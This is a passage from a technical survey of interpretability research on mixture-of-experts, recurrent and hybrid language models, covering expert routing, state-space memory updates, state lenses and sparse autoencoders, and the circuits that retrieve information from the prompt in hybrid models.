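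The experts used for two solutions overlapped by about 60% when different models answered the same question, and also when one model answered different questions. The overlap was considerably higher when the same model answered the same question. The writer's style therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the question does. Even 60% is a fairly large overlap, since two sets of 20 experts would have 15 in common out of 25 distinct experts. All the texts are competition mathematics, so the result is little evidence about whether mathematics and law use different experts.

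Their other experiments show that routing can change once a model starts to write. They gave Ling-mini pairs of prompts that differed in concept, style or language. Expert use was nearly identical while the model read the two prompts in each pair. During generation, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompts didn't indicate which would happen.

In gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used the same experts in the late layers. The researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen using a single hand-written paragraph. Prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but much more on generated text. Their explanation is that gpt-oss begins its responses in a fixed format, and its late layers already prepare those opening tokens while processing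 the input. Removing the chat formatting reduced the effect, and a version of ERNIE-4.5 without reasoning training didn't show it.

A survey of experts based only on prompts can therefore miss much of what they do, especially if it uses only the last prompt token. The standing-committee study didn't include gpt-oss, so its results may not have this cause, but repeating the study on generated text would be an easy way to check.

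### Switching experts on and off

Routing statistics can't show that an expert matters to the answer, so Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed committee members in individual layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. In layer 10, where they list only one committee member, accuracy fell to 9%. The experts are clearly important, but a model that stops answering may have lost an ability more basic than reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare the result with suppressing random experts or equally heavily used ones.

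Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguish "domain experts", which the router prefers on one kind of task, from "driver experts", whose routing scores strongly affect the output. They raised or lowered these experts' weights in three older MoE models by multiplying their logits by factors such as 1.2 or 0.8. On a test of recognizing emotions in dialogue, lowering the domain experts' weights reduced DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy from 60.8% to 55.6%, and lowering the driver experts' weights reduced it to 51.5%. In Mixtral, the domain experts mattered slightly more. Accuracy fell from 51.4% to 43.1% when their weights were lowered, and to 44.1% when the driver experts' weights were lowered. Raising the weights brought average gains of 2 to 3% across the models.

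The category of domain expert is not well supported in Hu and colleagues' study. By their definition, an expert scores high when the router selects it often and confidently in a domain, but they read low scores in their charts as signs of specialization. Their experiments show that routing weights affect accuracy. To show that an expert matters because of its domain, they would also need to weaken an equally active expert with no preference for that domain and compare the results.

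Ternovtsii and Bilak tested labels more directly in their small models. Blocking one expert that promotes words such as "before" and "after" reduced the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking an expert for places reduced the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but only about 1% of experts were in use, so a random one was probably inactive. Blocking experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" also had almost no effect, because the router seldom chose them on the test prompts. An accurate label for what an expert writes therefore doesn't show that the model relies on that expert for a given prompt.

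Bandarkar and colleagues' work on facts, described earlier, provides the strongest control in a large model. The experts found for one question mattered little for others. Their method leaves out experts that are active on many questions, so the result is compatible with a standing committee. One layer can contain both generalists needed for most answers and specialists needed for only a few.

### Which disagreements remain

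The evidence for token experts and the evidence for domain experts largely stop conflicting once studies specify the layer, the balancing method and the stage of training. The evidence for specialists also conflicts less with the evidence for a standing committee, because peak output and average routing weight identify different experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) adds that domains may not be clearly separated by expert even when neurons are specialized. The paper finds domain-specialized neurons concentrated in a few experts, but the sets of neurons for different domains overlap, so an expert can favor one domain without being dedicated to it.

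Researchers still disagree about whether people can name what experts do. Herbst and colleagues found labels that work for peak activity, while Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that total expert use over a long text is hard to describe simply. The training objective doesn't require experts to follow human categories. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis, 2025) found that, in a small model of hand-drawn sketches, groups the router learned on its own gave better reconstructions than groups based on human labels. To resolve the disagreement for a language model, researchers could label its experts, use the labels to predict routing and output on randomly chosen tokens, and report how much of each expert's total contribution the labels explain.

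It is also unclear whether sparse routing makes individual neurons easier to interpret. Testing this would require dense and MoE models trained on the same data, with equal numbers of candidate neurons and the same tokens for every probe. Until someone runs that comparison, it is risky to assume that very sparse models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro are easier to interpret. It is even riskier to assume that specific expert roles carry over to a proprietary MoE model such as Gemini, because those roles depend on training choices that Google hasn't disclosed. Features in the residual stream are better candidates for transfer, since the router uses them to choose experts.

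## Layers with a fixed-size memory

Expert routing changes a transformer's feed-forward layers and can leave attention unchanged, whereas recurrent layers replace attention. Hybrids such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 keep some softmax attention layers, which could implement a mechanism in place of the recurrent layers. Pure recurrent models such as Mamba have no softmax attention, so they are useful for testing which findings depend on it.

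### From a list of tokens to a matrix

A softmax attention layer stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the prompt. A recurrent layer keeps a matrix $S$, called the state, which stays the same size whether the prompt has ten tokens or a million. In linear attention, the simplest version, each token adds the outer product of its value and key to the state, and the layer reads the state by multiplying it by a query:

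$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t$$

Starting from an empty state and writing out the sum gives

$$o_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} v_\tau\,(k_\tau^\top q_t)$$

The layer returns a sum of the earlier values, each weighted by how well its key matches the current query, as in attention without the softmax. If all the keys are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, a query equal to one of them returns exactly that key's value. But a long prompt has more keys than there are perpendicular directions, so some keys have to overlap.

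Newer designs manage the limited space by forgetting. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, put the main ones in a common notation. Mamba-2, which Granite 4.0-H uses, shrinks the old state before each write by a factor $\gamma_t$ that depends on the input:

$$S_t = \gamma_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.5 uses, also erases whatever the state holds under the new key:

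$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ works like Mamba-2's decay, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the erasing and writing. Without decay ($\alpha_t = 1$), the same update is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Under the delta rule, the layer retrieves the value already stored under $k_t$ and writes only the difference between it and the new value. This update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error of the lookup, so the state behaves like a small model that is trained further on each token.

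### Two pairs in a small memory

Suppose a state has to hold two pairs. The first has key $(1, 0)$ and value $(1, 0)$, and the second has key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and value $(0, 1)$. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. After linear attention writes both pairs, reading with the first key gives

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

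The layer returns the right value plus 60% of the wrong one. The table compares the update rules, with decay factors of 0.5 and $\beta = 1$:

| Update rule | Read with first key (correct: 1, 0) | Read with second key (correct: 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
| Mamba-2 | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.3, 1) |
| Delta rule without decay | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Gated DeltaNet | (0.32, 0.6) | (0, 1) |

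Decay makes the newer pair easier to read and the older one harder. In the Mamba-2 row, the first key now returns more of the wrong value than the right one. The delta rule returns the second value perfectly, but erasing what was stored under the second key also removed part of the first pair. The delta rule's advantage is clearest when a key repeats with a new value, because it replaces the old value, while linear attention returns the sum of both.

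### How many pairs fit

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, calculated how quickly this blurring makes a lookup fail. They studied a simplified Mamba, which is linear attention preceded by a short convolution, on a task like Arora and colleagues' key-value lookup. If the stored keys have $N$ dimensions and the values have $D$, the chance of a correct answer after $F$ pairs from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens is approximately

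$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F + N}} - \sqrt{2\log V}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term compares the right value's signal with the noise from the other pairs, and the second accounts for the many wrong tokens that might score higher by chance. With 16 pairs and 1,024 tokens, the formula gives a success rate of about 19% if $N$ and $D$ are both 16, 81% if they are 32, and over 99.9% if they are 64. The memory a model needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of pairs but only slowly with the vocabulary.

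Trained versions of the simplified model followed this curve closely. Full Mamba models did too, after the researchers adjusted one constant to fit. The researchers reported the best of several seeds for each size, so the formula describes what a model could store, which may be more than training usually achieves. State size isn't the only factor. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), the paper that introduced Mamba-2, found that it did much better than the original Mamba at a similar task even when their states were the same size.

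Large recurrent models trained on ordinary text still have trouble with retrieval. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained pure recurrent models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and asked them for a birth year stated in a passage. When the passage had only 500 tokens of background text, they all did worse than transformers of the same size, even the ones that matched or beat those transformers on standard benchmarks.

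### What replaces the attention table

After the two writes in the example, the linear-attention state holds four numbers, and nothing in them shows which part came from which pair. Researchers can't look up an attention weight in a recurrent layer. They also can't corrupt the key of one earlier token, because the layer no longer stores it.

They can, however, compute an implicit attention table from the keys and queries. In linear attention, the weight of an earlier token $\tau$ at position $t$ is the dot product $k_\tau^\top q_t$ from the sum above. In Mamba-2, it also includes every decay factor since the write:

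$$A_{t\tau} = \left(\prod_{s=\tau+1}^{t} \gamma_s\right) k_\tau^\top q_t$$

In Gated DeltaNet, the weight also depends on every key the layer has written in between. In the example, with the same keys, the first pair's implicit weight for the second key is 0.6 under linear attention and 0 under the delta rule.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which covers image models, describes how a reformulation of this kind lets researchers apply transformer-style methods to Mamba. The resulting attention weights need more careful interpretation than softmax weights, because they can be negative and don't have to sum to one. Mamba's short convolution also mixes each position with its neighbors before these weights are applied, so a high weight on a position isn't necessarily a high weight on the token there. Finally, a gate rescales the layer's output entry by entry, so a value with a high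 weight may barely reach the residual stream.

Recurrent layers add their outputs to the residual stream just as attention layers do, so researchers can still patch layer outputs and use direct logit attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders on the stream.

Patching the state is less precise. A state combines everything the layer has kept from the earlier tokens, so copying it from another prompt brings over all the differences between the prompts. The change also affects every later token. Patching the state can still be informative. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, copying the states of three layers into a hybrid model made it answer the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. To study a single token, researchers can delete or replace its write as the layer adds it to the state, then let the model continue.

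### Early tests of transformer methods

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the first broad test in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applying three methods to two recurrent neural networks (RNNs), Mamba and RWKV.

The researchers first tested steering vectors. A steering vector is the average difference between activations on examples that show a behavior and examples that don't, and adding it to the residual stream should make the behavior more likely. Across seven behaviors, steering changed a behavior's probability by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and by at most 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same data. Steering barely affected sycophancy or refusal in either model. The researchers used the best layer for each steering strength, so steering at one fixed layer could have less effect.

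They also steered the recurrent state. A single addition to RWKV's state, just before its response, made the model tell a story in French. Steering the residual stream and the state together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the stream already alters later states.

The second method was the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first applies a learned correction for each layer. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, it predicted the next token better than the plain logit lens, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

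For the third test, they fine-tuned Mamba to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". Probes trained only on Alice prompts could still recover the right answer from the model's activations on Bob prompts. The probes also worked on questions harder than those they were trained on, with scores above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

The tuned lens and the probes read only the residual stream, which transformers also have, so their success on recurrent models shows little about whether researchers can read the recurrent state.

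### Reading the state

More recently, Wang and Reid (2026) studied the state directly in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. They adapted the Jacobian lens, which estimates how small changes in an activation affect the final residual stream, averaged over many texts. Multiplying an activation by this average derivative and applying the unembedding gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes more likely. They fitted lenses to the residual streams and recurrent states of four Mamba models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters.

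They then looked for concepts that a model needs but the prompt doesn't name. In every Mamba model, reading the stream and state together found these concepts better than reading the stream alone on at least five of six kinds of task. In Mamba-2, the score on two-step questions was 0.48 for the stream alone, 0.56 for the state alone and 0.68 for both, where 1 means the right concept always came first.

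One prompt was a question about the northern border of the state that contains the Space Needle. In one layer's memory state, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and returned at the last token. But the lens doesn't always find the needed concept in the memory state. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" never reached the memory state's top 100, and the model still answered correctly.

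Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words. Toward the end of a list, the lens found about seven earlier words in the states of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, compared with two in the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer. This comparison puts Pythia at a disadvantage, because transformers store earlier words in their attention keys and values, which the lens didn't read.

Editing what the lens found gave less consistent results. Wang and Reid's best method for replacing one concept with another put the new concept among Mamba-2's five most likely next tokens in 333 of 335 trials. But the models often failed to use the new concept in their reasoning. For example, replacing Einstein with Newton in a question about the scientist's first name should change the answer to "Isaac", but the edited models often produced the new concept instead of the answer. On Mamba-3, editing the state alone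 gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the state and stream together gave it in none. Pythia, a transformer, had the same problem. With an older editing method, it gave the requested answer in 5 of 90 trials, and the three Mamba models tested gave it in 6 or 7.

### Sparse autoencoders for the state

If an ordinary SAE treats the state as one long vector, each entry in its dictionary may mix the writes of several tokens. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) restricts each entry to a single outer product $a_i b_i^\top$, the same form as one token's write in Gated DeltaNet, so one entry can replace one write. For a 128 × 128 state, each entry needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384.

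Young trained these SAEs mainly on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model, using the states of its Gated DeltaNet layers on 5,000 web passages. The causal test removes a token's write, inserts the most active dictionary entry in its place, and lets the model continue. It then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from those of the unedited model. If the entry captures what the write contributed, the probabilities should move less than when the test only removes the write.

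| Model | Type | How often replacing the write beat deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Hybrid, Gated DeltaNet | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | Pure recurrent | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid, Gated DeltaNet | 48% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | Pure recurrent | 45.3% |

The RWKV-7 figure comes from a separate comparison in which Mamba-2 scored 83%. In both models where the method worked, a random entry with the same coefficient usually did more harm than deleting the write, so the learned directions matter.

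Replacing a write with an SAE entry often disturbs the output less than deleting it, but the difference can be modest. In layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the median disturbance from deletion was 2.7 times that from replacement, but in layers 1 and 17 it was only about 1.4 times. Most entries also point in quite different directions from the writes they replace, and in Mamba-2 a closer match didn't make an entry a better substitute. When Young trained the SAE again with a different seed, fewer than 1% of the individual entries reappeared. It would therefore be premature to treat each entry as a feature that the model uses.

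Young also derived a formula for how adding an entry to the state changes a later token's logit:

$$\Delta\,\text{logit} \approx G\,(b_i \cdot q_t)\,(a_i \cdot u)$$

Here $G$ is the product of the decay factors since the write, $q_t$ is the query that reads the state, and $u$ is the token's unembedding vector. For eight entries in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the formula closely predicted the measured changes (median $R^2 = 0.98$). When Young used it to choose new directions to write, the formula predicted the sign of the change correctly 85% of the time but predicted the size poorly. In Qwen3.5-4B and Mamba-2, the formula did worse than always predicting the average change.

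The formula still worked for steering the smaller Qwen model. Young wrote the directions of tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal strength. The share of continuations containing the chosen token rose from 33% to 100%. The same edit had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials. Young suggests that the shape of a model's writes explains some of these differences. However, Young treats Mamba-2's writes as diagonal, while Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe them as outer products. This disagreement makes it harder to say why the method failed on Mamba-2.

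Methods that work on the residual stream have therefore carried over well, at least in models with up to seven billion parameters. Methods that work on the recurrent state can recover useful information, but their causal effects vary so much between models that a tool tested on one recurrent design may not work on another.

### Which mechanisms carry over

Recall of facts learned in training looks much the same in both kinds of model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used patching to find which parts of Mamba matter when it completes a factual statement. Components in the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject, and later layers mattered most at the last token of the prompt, as in transformers. Rank-one edits, which add a single outer product to a weight matrix, could also insert new facts. This is evidence for similar components at similar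 depths. Factual recall may be one of the easiest cases for transfer, though, because the fact is in the weights and the state has to carry little more than the subject's identity over a short prompt.

Looking something up in the prompt depends much more on the kind of memory, and varies even among recurrent models. Arora and colleagues found that DeltaNet and Mamba came close to solving their lookup task, while two other recurrent designs, H3 and Hyena, failed. Mamba relied on its short convolution. So did the simplified Mamba that Koren and colleagues studied, which failed completely without it. In that version, the convolution combines each token with the one before it, and the state stores the resulting pairs. The state looks like random numbers, but the researchers recovered the table of keys and values by using the model's own weights to map the state back to the vocabulary.

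The convolution may also explain part of the delta rule's success. Allen-Zhu compared an improved Gated DeltaNet with a simpler form of gated linear attention, and Gated DeltaNet scored higher at every model size. Adding more short convolutions to both almost eliminated the difference. Allen-Zhu suggests that the more complex update may do little more than mix neighboring tokens. These benchmark scores can't establish what happens inside the models, but they are a good reason to test the convolutions in a Gated DeltaNet model before attributing a behavior to the delta rule.

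A resemblance between the architectures can also be hard to trace to specific parts. Transformers often give disproportionate attention to a few tokens, such as the first one, which are called attention sinks. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) describes a counterpart in Mamba-2, where boundary tokens such as newlines strongly activate a gate that controls the state. This pattern is easy to detect, but causal tests don't identify a unique circuit behind it.

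On current evidence, a reasonable first guess is that a recurrent model recalls a learned fact in the same place as a transformer. Identifying the component that finds information in the prompt requires a new experiment on the recurrent model, because its convolution may do work that an attention head does in a transformer.

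## How hybrid models retrieve information from the prompt

Retrieval, meaning finding a particular item earlier in the prompt, is a demanding test of whether a transformer mechanism carries over to hybrid models. Dense transformers retrieve with attention heads, and hybrids replace most attention layers with recurrent ones. If the remaining attention layers work as they do in a dense transformer, findings about retrieval heads should carry over. But the recurrent layers might do some of what attention does in a dense model.

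### Gather and aggregate heads

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traced retrieval in multiple-choice questions to two kinds of head. A gather head copies the content of each answer option to the option's last token, a line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to these line breaks and gives most weight to the one for the correct option, which lets the model output the right letter. Induction is similar in that one head marks a position and a later head uses the mark to find it.

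They tested this in Llama-3.1-8B after removing its last 14 layers and, in the last two remaining layers, every head except one gather head and one aggregate head. The reduced model still scored 66% on MMLU. Without the gather head it scored 24%, and without the aggregate head 26%, which is about what guessing would give. These removals barely changed its scores on tests of general knowledge. The two heads matter more in the reduced model than in the complete one, because it has few other heads that could compensate. In the complete Llama, removing the gather head lowered lookup accuracy in a 20-entry dictionary from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%.

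Bick and colleagues found the same two steps, gathering and aggregating, in two Mamba models. MMLU accuracy held up when they restricted selected recurrent heads to only gathering or only aggregating. Recurrent heads focus less sharply, so a model needs more of them. The reduced Llama reached 98% of its score with one aggregate head, while Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four to reach 86%. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, had found that Mamba and transformers retrieve information differently. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the small models and artificial task in that study. Gather-and-aggregate is also a coarser description, so two models could both fit it while storing the association at different positions.

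In hybrids, aggregation seems to move to the attention layers. Zamba2-7B has one attention layer for every six Mamba-2 layers. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine of its attention heads from reading at the last position, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its general knowledge score stayed at about 70%. They also put single Llama layers into a Mamba-2 copy of Llama that scored 33%. Most replacements didn't help, but the layer with the aggregate heads raised the score to 50%, and two heads from that layer were enough to produce the whole gain.

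Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) later used this to build hybrids in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They kept 10 of the attention heads in a one-billion-parameter transformer, about 2%, and trained recurrent heads to imitate the others. The resulting hybrid recovered over 95% of the original model's performance on tasks that rely heavily on retrieval.

### Cutting off one kind of memory

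Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, go further and claim that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention. They asked Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma to retrieve a piece of information hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated text. Accuracy fell to zero when they switched off every attention head. Repeating the context and question, which can help recurrent models, did not restore it. Keeping about 15% of the heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. In the smaller RecurrentGemma, blocking only the attention to the hidden information while the model wrote its answer cut accuracy from 50% to 4%.

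Switching off every head also distorts the input to all later layers, as Michalak and Abreu acknowledge, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the recurrent layers stored nothing.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports a gentler intervention on Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B (which runs attention and Mamba side by side in each layer). After the model read a context, the researchers kept either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent state, reset the other, and then asked a question. With only the keys and values, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up dictionary values and list items, but they got none right with only the recurrent state.

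Following instructions, by contrast, depended mainly on the recurrent state. When the context contained an instruction such as "answer only in French", a model with only the recurrent state followed it 70% to 80% as often as the complete model. A model with only the keys and values almost never did, although it could still name the requested language when asked. Because resetting one memory could itself disrupt the model, Afendulev and colleagues also combined the keys and values from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the dictionary value from the first context, in the language requested in the second.

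These experiments show that exact items reach the answer mainly through attention, but not how attention selects the right item. Afendulev and colleagues let the recurrent layers process the question, and Michalak and Abreu left those layers running throughout, so the recurrent layers could still have determined which item attention selected.

### Recurrent layers that build the query

*Who Asks, Who Answers* tests this possibility. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", followed by a question about one key. The study covers Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. Intact models correctly answered at least 99% of the prompts in the main format.

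The researchers first cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn and read out its prediction. Retrieval accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19, a softmax layer, and then jumped to two thirds of the full model's level. They call this layer the reader. They then tested two interventions on each block of three recurrent layers between softmax layers. Removal sets the block's recurrent outputs to zero everywhere. Transplantation runs the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copies the block's output at the final token from one run into the other. If that output determines what the reader looks up, the model should answer the question from the prompt that supplied the output.

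| Recurrent block in Qwen3.5-9B | Correct answers after removal | Answers redirected by transplantation |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–2 | 1% | 0% |
| Layers 16–18, just before the reader | 100% | 99% |

No other block redirected any answers. On two other prompt formats, transplanting layers 16–18 redirected 97% and 98% of answers. The paper calls the first block "Encode" and the block before the reader "Address".

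Removing the Address block cut the reader's attention to the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06 and halved the model's preference for the right value over an alternative. The model still answered correctly because two later softmax layers recovered the answer.

The Address block affects the reader mainly by building the query at the final token, rather than through the keys stored for the dictionary entries. The researchers tested this by computing the reader's attention with the query from a run without the block and the keys from a normal run. The reader then favored the right entry on only about half of the prompts. With the normal query and the keys from the run without the block, it favored the right entry every time.

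The model builds the query from its recurrent state, which already holds the key from the question by the time the model reaches the final token. This is why copying that state from another prompt just before the final token changed the answer, as described earlier. Replacing only the block's input at the final token redirected no answers.

The Encode block has a simpler role in retrieval. The researchers replaced it with one fixed linear map, applied to each token separately, and retrieval accuracy stayed at 100%. But on ordinary text, the replacement raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.6 to 44.7.

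### Moving the block between model families

If the Address block performs the same computation in Qwen3.5 and Granite, a block from one family should work in the other. The two families represent information in different directions, so the researchers fitted linear maps to translate between them, without changing either model's weights.

| Block taken from | Placed in | Accuracy without the block | Accuracy with a linear map instead | Accuracy with the other model's block |
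|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 1% | 24% | 92% |
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0 7B | 0% | 14% | 94% |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 46% |

The translation maps don't explain the first three results, because the same transplanted block reached at most 28% when its recurrent computation was switched off. Two recurrent designs with different update rules can therefore perform the same function in the same circuit.

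The fourth result is much weaker, even allowing for a lower ceiling. The researchers cut Qwen3.5-9B off after its reader so that later layers couldn't compensate, and the intact version scored 75%. Granite 4.0 7B has two readers, each with its own Address block, and the two blocks together don't replace Qwen's single block well. How the model distributes the work seems to have mattered more here than the type of recurrent layer. All four results concern short dictionaries, and a model with a borrowed block might still write ordinary text poorly.

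The arrangement also changes with size within one family. The next table gives the results of removing or transplanting all the Address blocks together in six Qwen3.5 models:

| Model | Address blocks | Correct answers after removal | Answers redirected by transplantation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
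| 35B-A3B (MoE) | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In the smaller models, the first reader influences the later ones, so one Address block can redirect them all. In the two largest models, different blocks direct different readers, and no single block can change the answer. The MoE model depends on its Address blocks far more than the dense 27B model does, but experts may not be the reason, because the two models also differ in depth and width.

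### Following a key that the question doesn't name

In the dictionary task, the question includes the key. Kale and colleagues studied questions in which the model has to work out the key first. Suppose the prompt is "The ball belongs to Alice. Alice is in the office. Where is the ball?" The model needs the key "Alice" to find the answer, but the question mentions only the ball.

Their experiment copies the state of the residual stream at the final token from this story into another one, at the input to a chosen layer. The second story asks about a pen and places people differently. Each possible content of the copied state predicts a different answer:

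| If the copied state contains | The second story's model should favor |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office, where the first story puts Alice |
| The key "Alice" | Garden, where the second story puts Alice |
| The position of the fact in the list | Kitchen, which the second story gives at that position |
| None of these | No place in particular |

A fourth place, the hall, fits none of the three explanations and serves as a baseline. If $\Delta\ell$ is the change in a place's logit after the transplant, the effects of the key, the position and the finished answer are

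$$\kappa = \Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}), \quad \pi = \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}), \quad \alpha = \Delta\ell(\text{office}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

Kale and colleagues repeated the transplant at every layer of the twelve models, which included dense transformers, hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, and hybrids that run both in parallel. Each prompt had 17 facts, and most of the measurements used arbitrary codes or names with two-digit numbers instead of people and rooms.

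In every model, the effect of the key was largest at the input to the layer where the effect of the finished answer rose most. In the alternating hybrids, that layer was always an attention layer. The key's effect then fell as the answer's rose. A probe could still read the key after that point in 62% to 86% of cases (chance was 33%). A researcher relying on probes alone could therefore wrongly conclude that later layers were still using the key.

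Nemotron-H retrieves information mainly through attention. Of the total rise in the answer effect, 95% occurred at its four attention layers, although the model also has 24 recurrent layers. In the attention layer with the largest rise, eight of the 32 heads reproduced nearly all of the key's effect. The rise was spread over the equivalent of about two attention layers in the alternating hybrids, compared with about three to eight in dense transformers and parallel hybrids.

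The recurrent layers before that attention layer pass the key to it. In Nemotron-H, Kale and colleagues replaced the outputs of three of these recurrent layers with outputs from a run whose key was Bob. The model's tendency to look up Alice dropped to 10% of its normal strength, compared with 72% when they did the same to three similar layers that had contributed little to the key. But the first replacement produced only 31% of the normal lookup for Bob, compared with 26% for the second. The model needs the first three layers to find Alice, but they contain only part of the information that attention needs to find someone else.

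Dense models also differed from one another. At the point where the key effect peaked, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B relied mainly on the key, as Nemotron-H did. Qwen2.5-7B relied about equally on the key and the fact's position, and Qwen2.5-14B relied more on position. Attention does the lookup in all of these models, but whether a model is a hybrid doesn't predict whether attention searches by key or by position.

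### A second lookup after the last attention layer

Some hybrids can also retrieve information from recurrent memory. Several recurrent layers usually follow the last attention layer, and Kale and colleagues changed what those layers had stored. They made two memories from stories that were identical except that Alice and Bob had swapped places, and installed each in turn while the model answered the question about the ball. They kept everything else the same, including the output of the attention layers.

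In four of seven hybrids, the exchange moved the answer toward the place stored for Alice in the installed memory, multiplying the odds of that place by 1.3 to 2.7. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H. When the researchers also rearranged the facts in the two models they tested further, the effect followed Alice's name more than the position of her fact, which means these models look up information by content, as attention does.

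The installed memory rarely decides the answer, because attention has already given another place a much higher score. When Kale and colleagues removed the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the share of cases in which the place from the installed memory was the top answer rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, but by only 1.4 points in the weakest of the four models.

The claim that retrieval depends exclusively on attention is therefore too strong for hybrids in general. Afendulev and colleagues counted only correct answers, so a model would score zero on their test if the correct answer became more likely but never ranked first. RecurrentGemma, which Michalak and Abreu studied, is a special case because its recurrent layers store a vector rather than a matrix and so have no direct way to look up a value by its key. Kale and colleagues also found no second lookup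 in the 9-billion-parameter version.

Architecture alone doesn't predict whether a model performs the second lookup. Nvidia made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by pruning a 12-billion-parameter model and training it further, and the smaller model performs the lookup while the original doesn't. The task also matters, since Nemotron-H performed the lookup for places but not for numbers.

### Why removal and transplantation disagree

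In Qwen3.5-9B, removal tests identify the Encode block as important for retrieval, while transplantation tests identify the Address block. Removing the Encode block's recurrent computation raised perplexity from 10.6 to 1,059, so the model could barely predict ordinary text. A model this impaired would be expected to fail at retrieval too, so its failure isn't evidence that the block specializes in retrieval. Removing the Address block had little effect on accuracy because later blocks carry a weaker copy of the same signal. When the Address block is present, its stronger signal normally overrides that copy.

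Kale and colleagues found similar redundancy in Nemotron-3-Nano, where one attention layer uses the key to look up the answer and a later attention layer repeats the lookup. A recurrent layer between them rebuilds the key, but its contribution is clear only when researchers first remove the key from the layers before the first lookup. Replacing the recurrent layer's output then eliminates 64% of what remains of the second lookup.

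Removing a component tests whether it is necessary, and transplanting it tests whether it is sufficient, as with the two directions of activation patching. The result of a transplant also depends on which layers are transplanted together. *Who Asks, Who Answers* ran this test on two Qwen models. In both, transplanting any single recurrent layer changed no answers, while transplanting all three together changed nearly all of them. A standard patching study, which tests one layer at a time, would therefore have missed the Address block.

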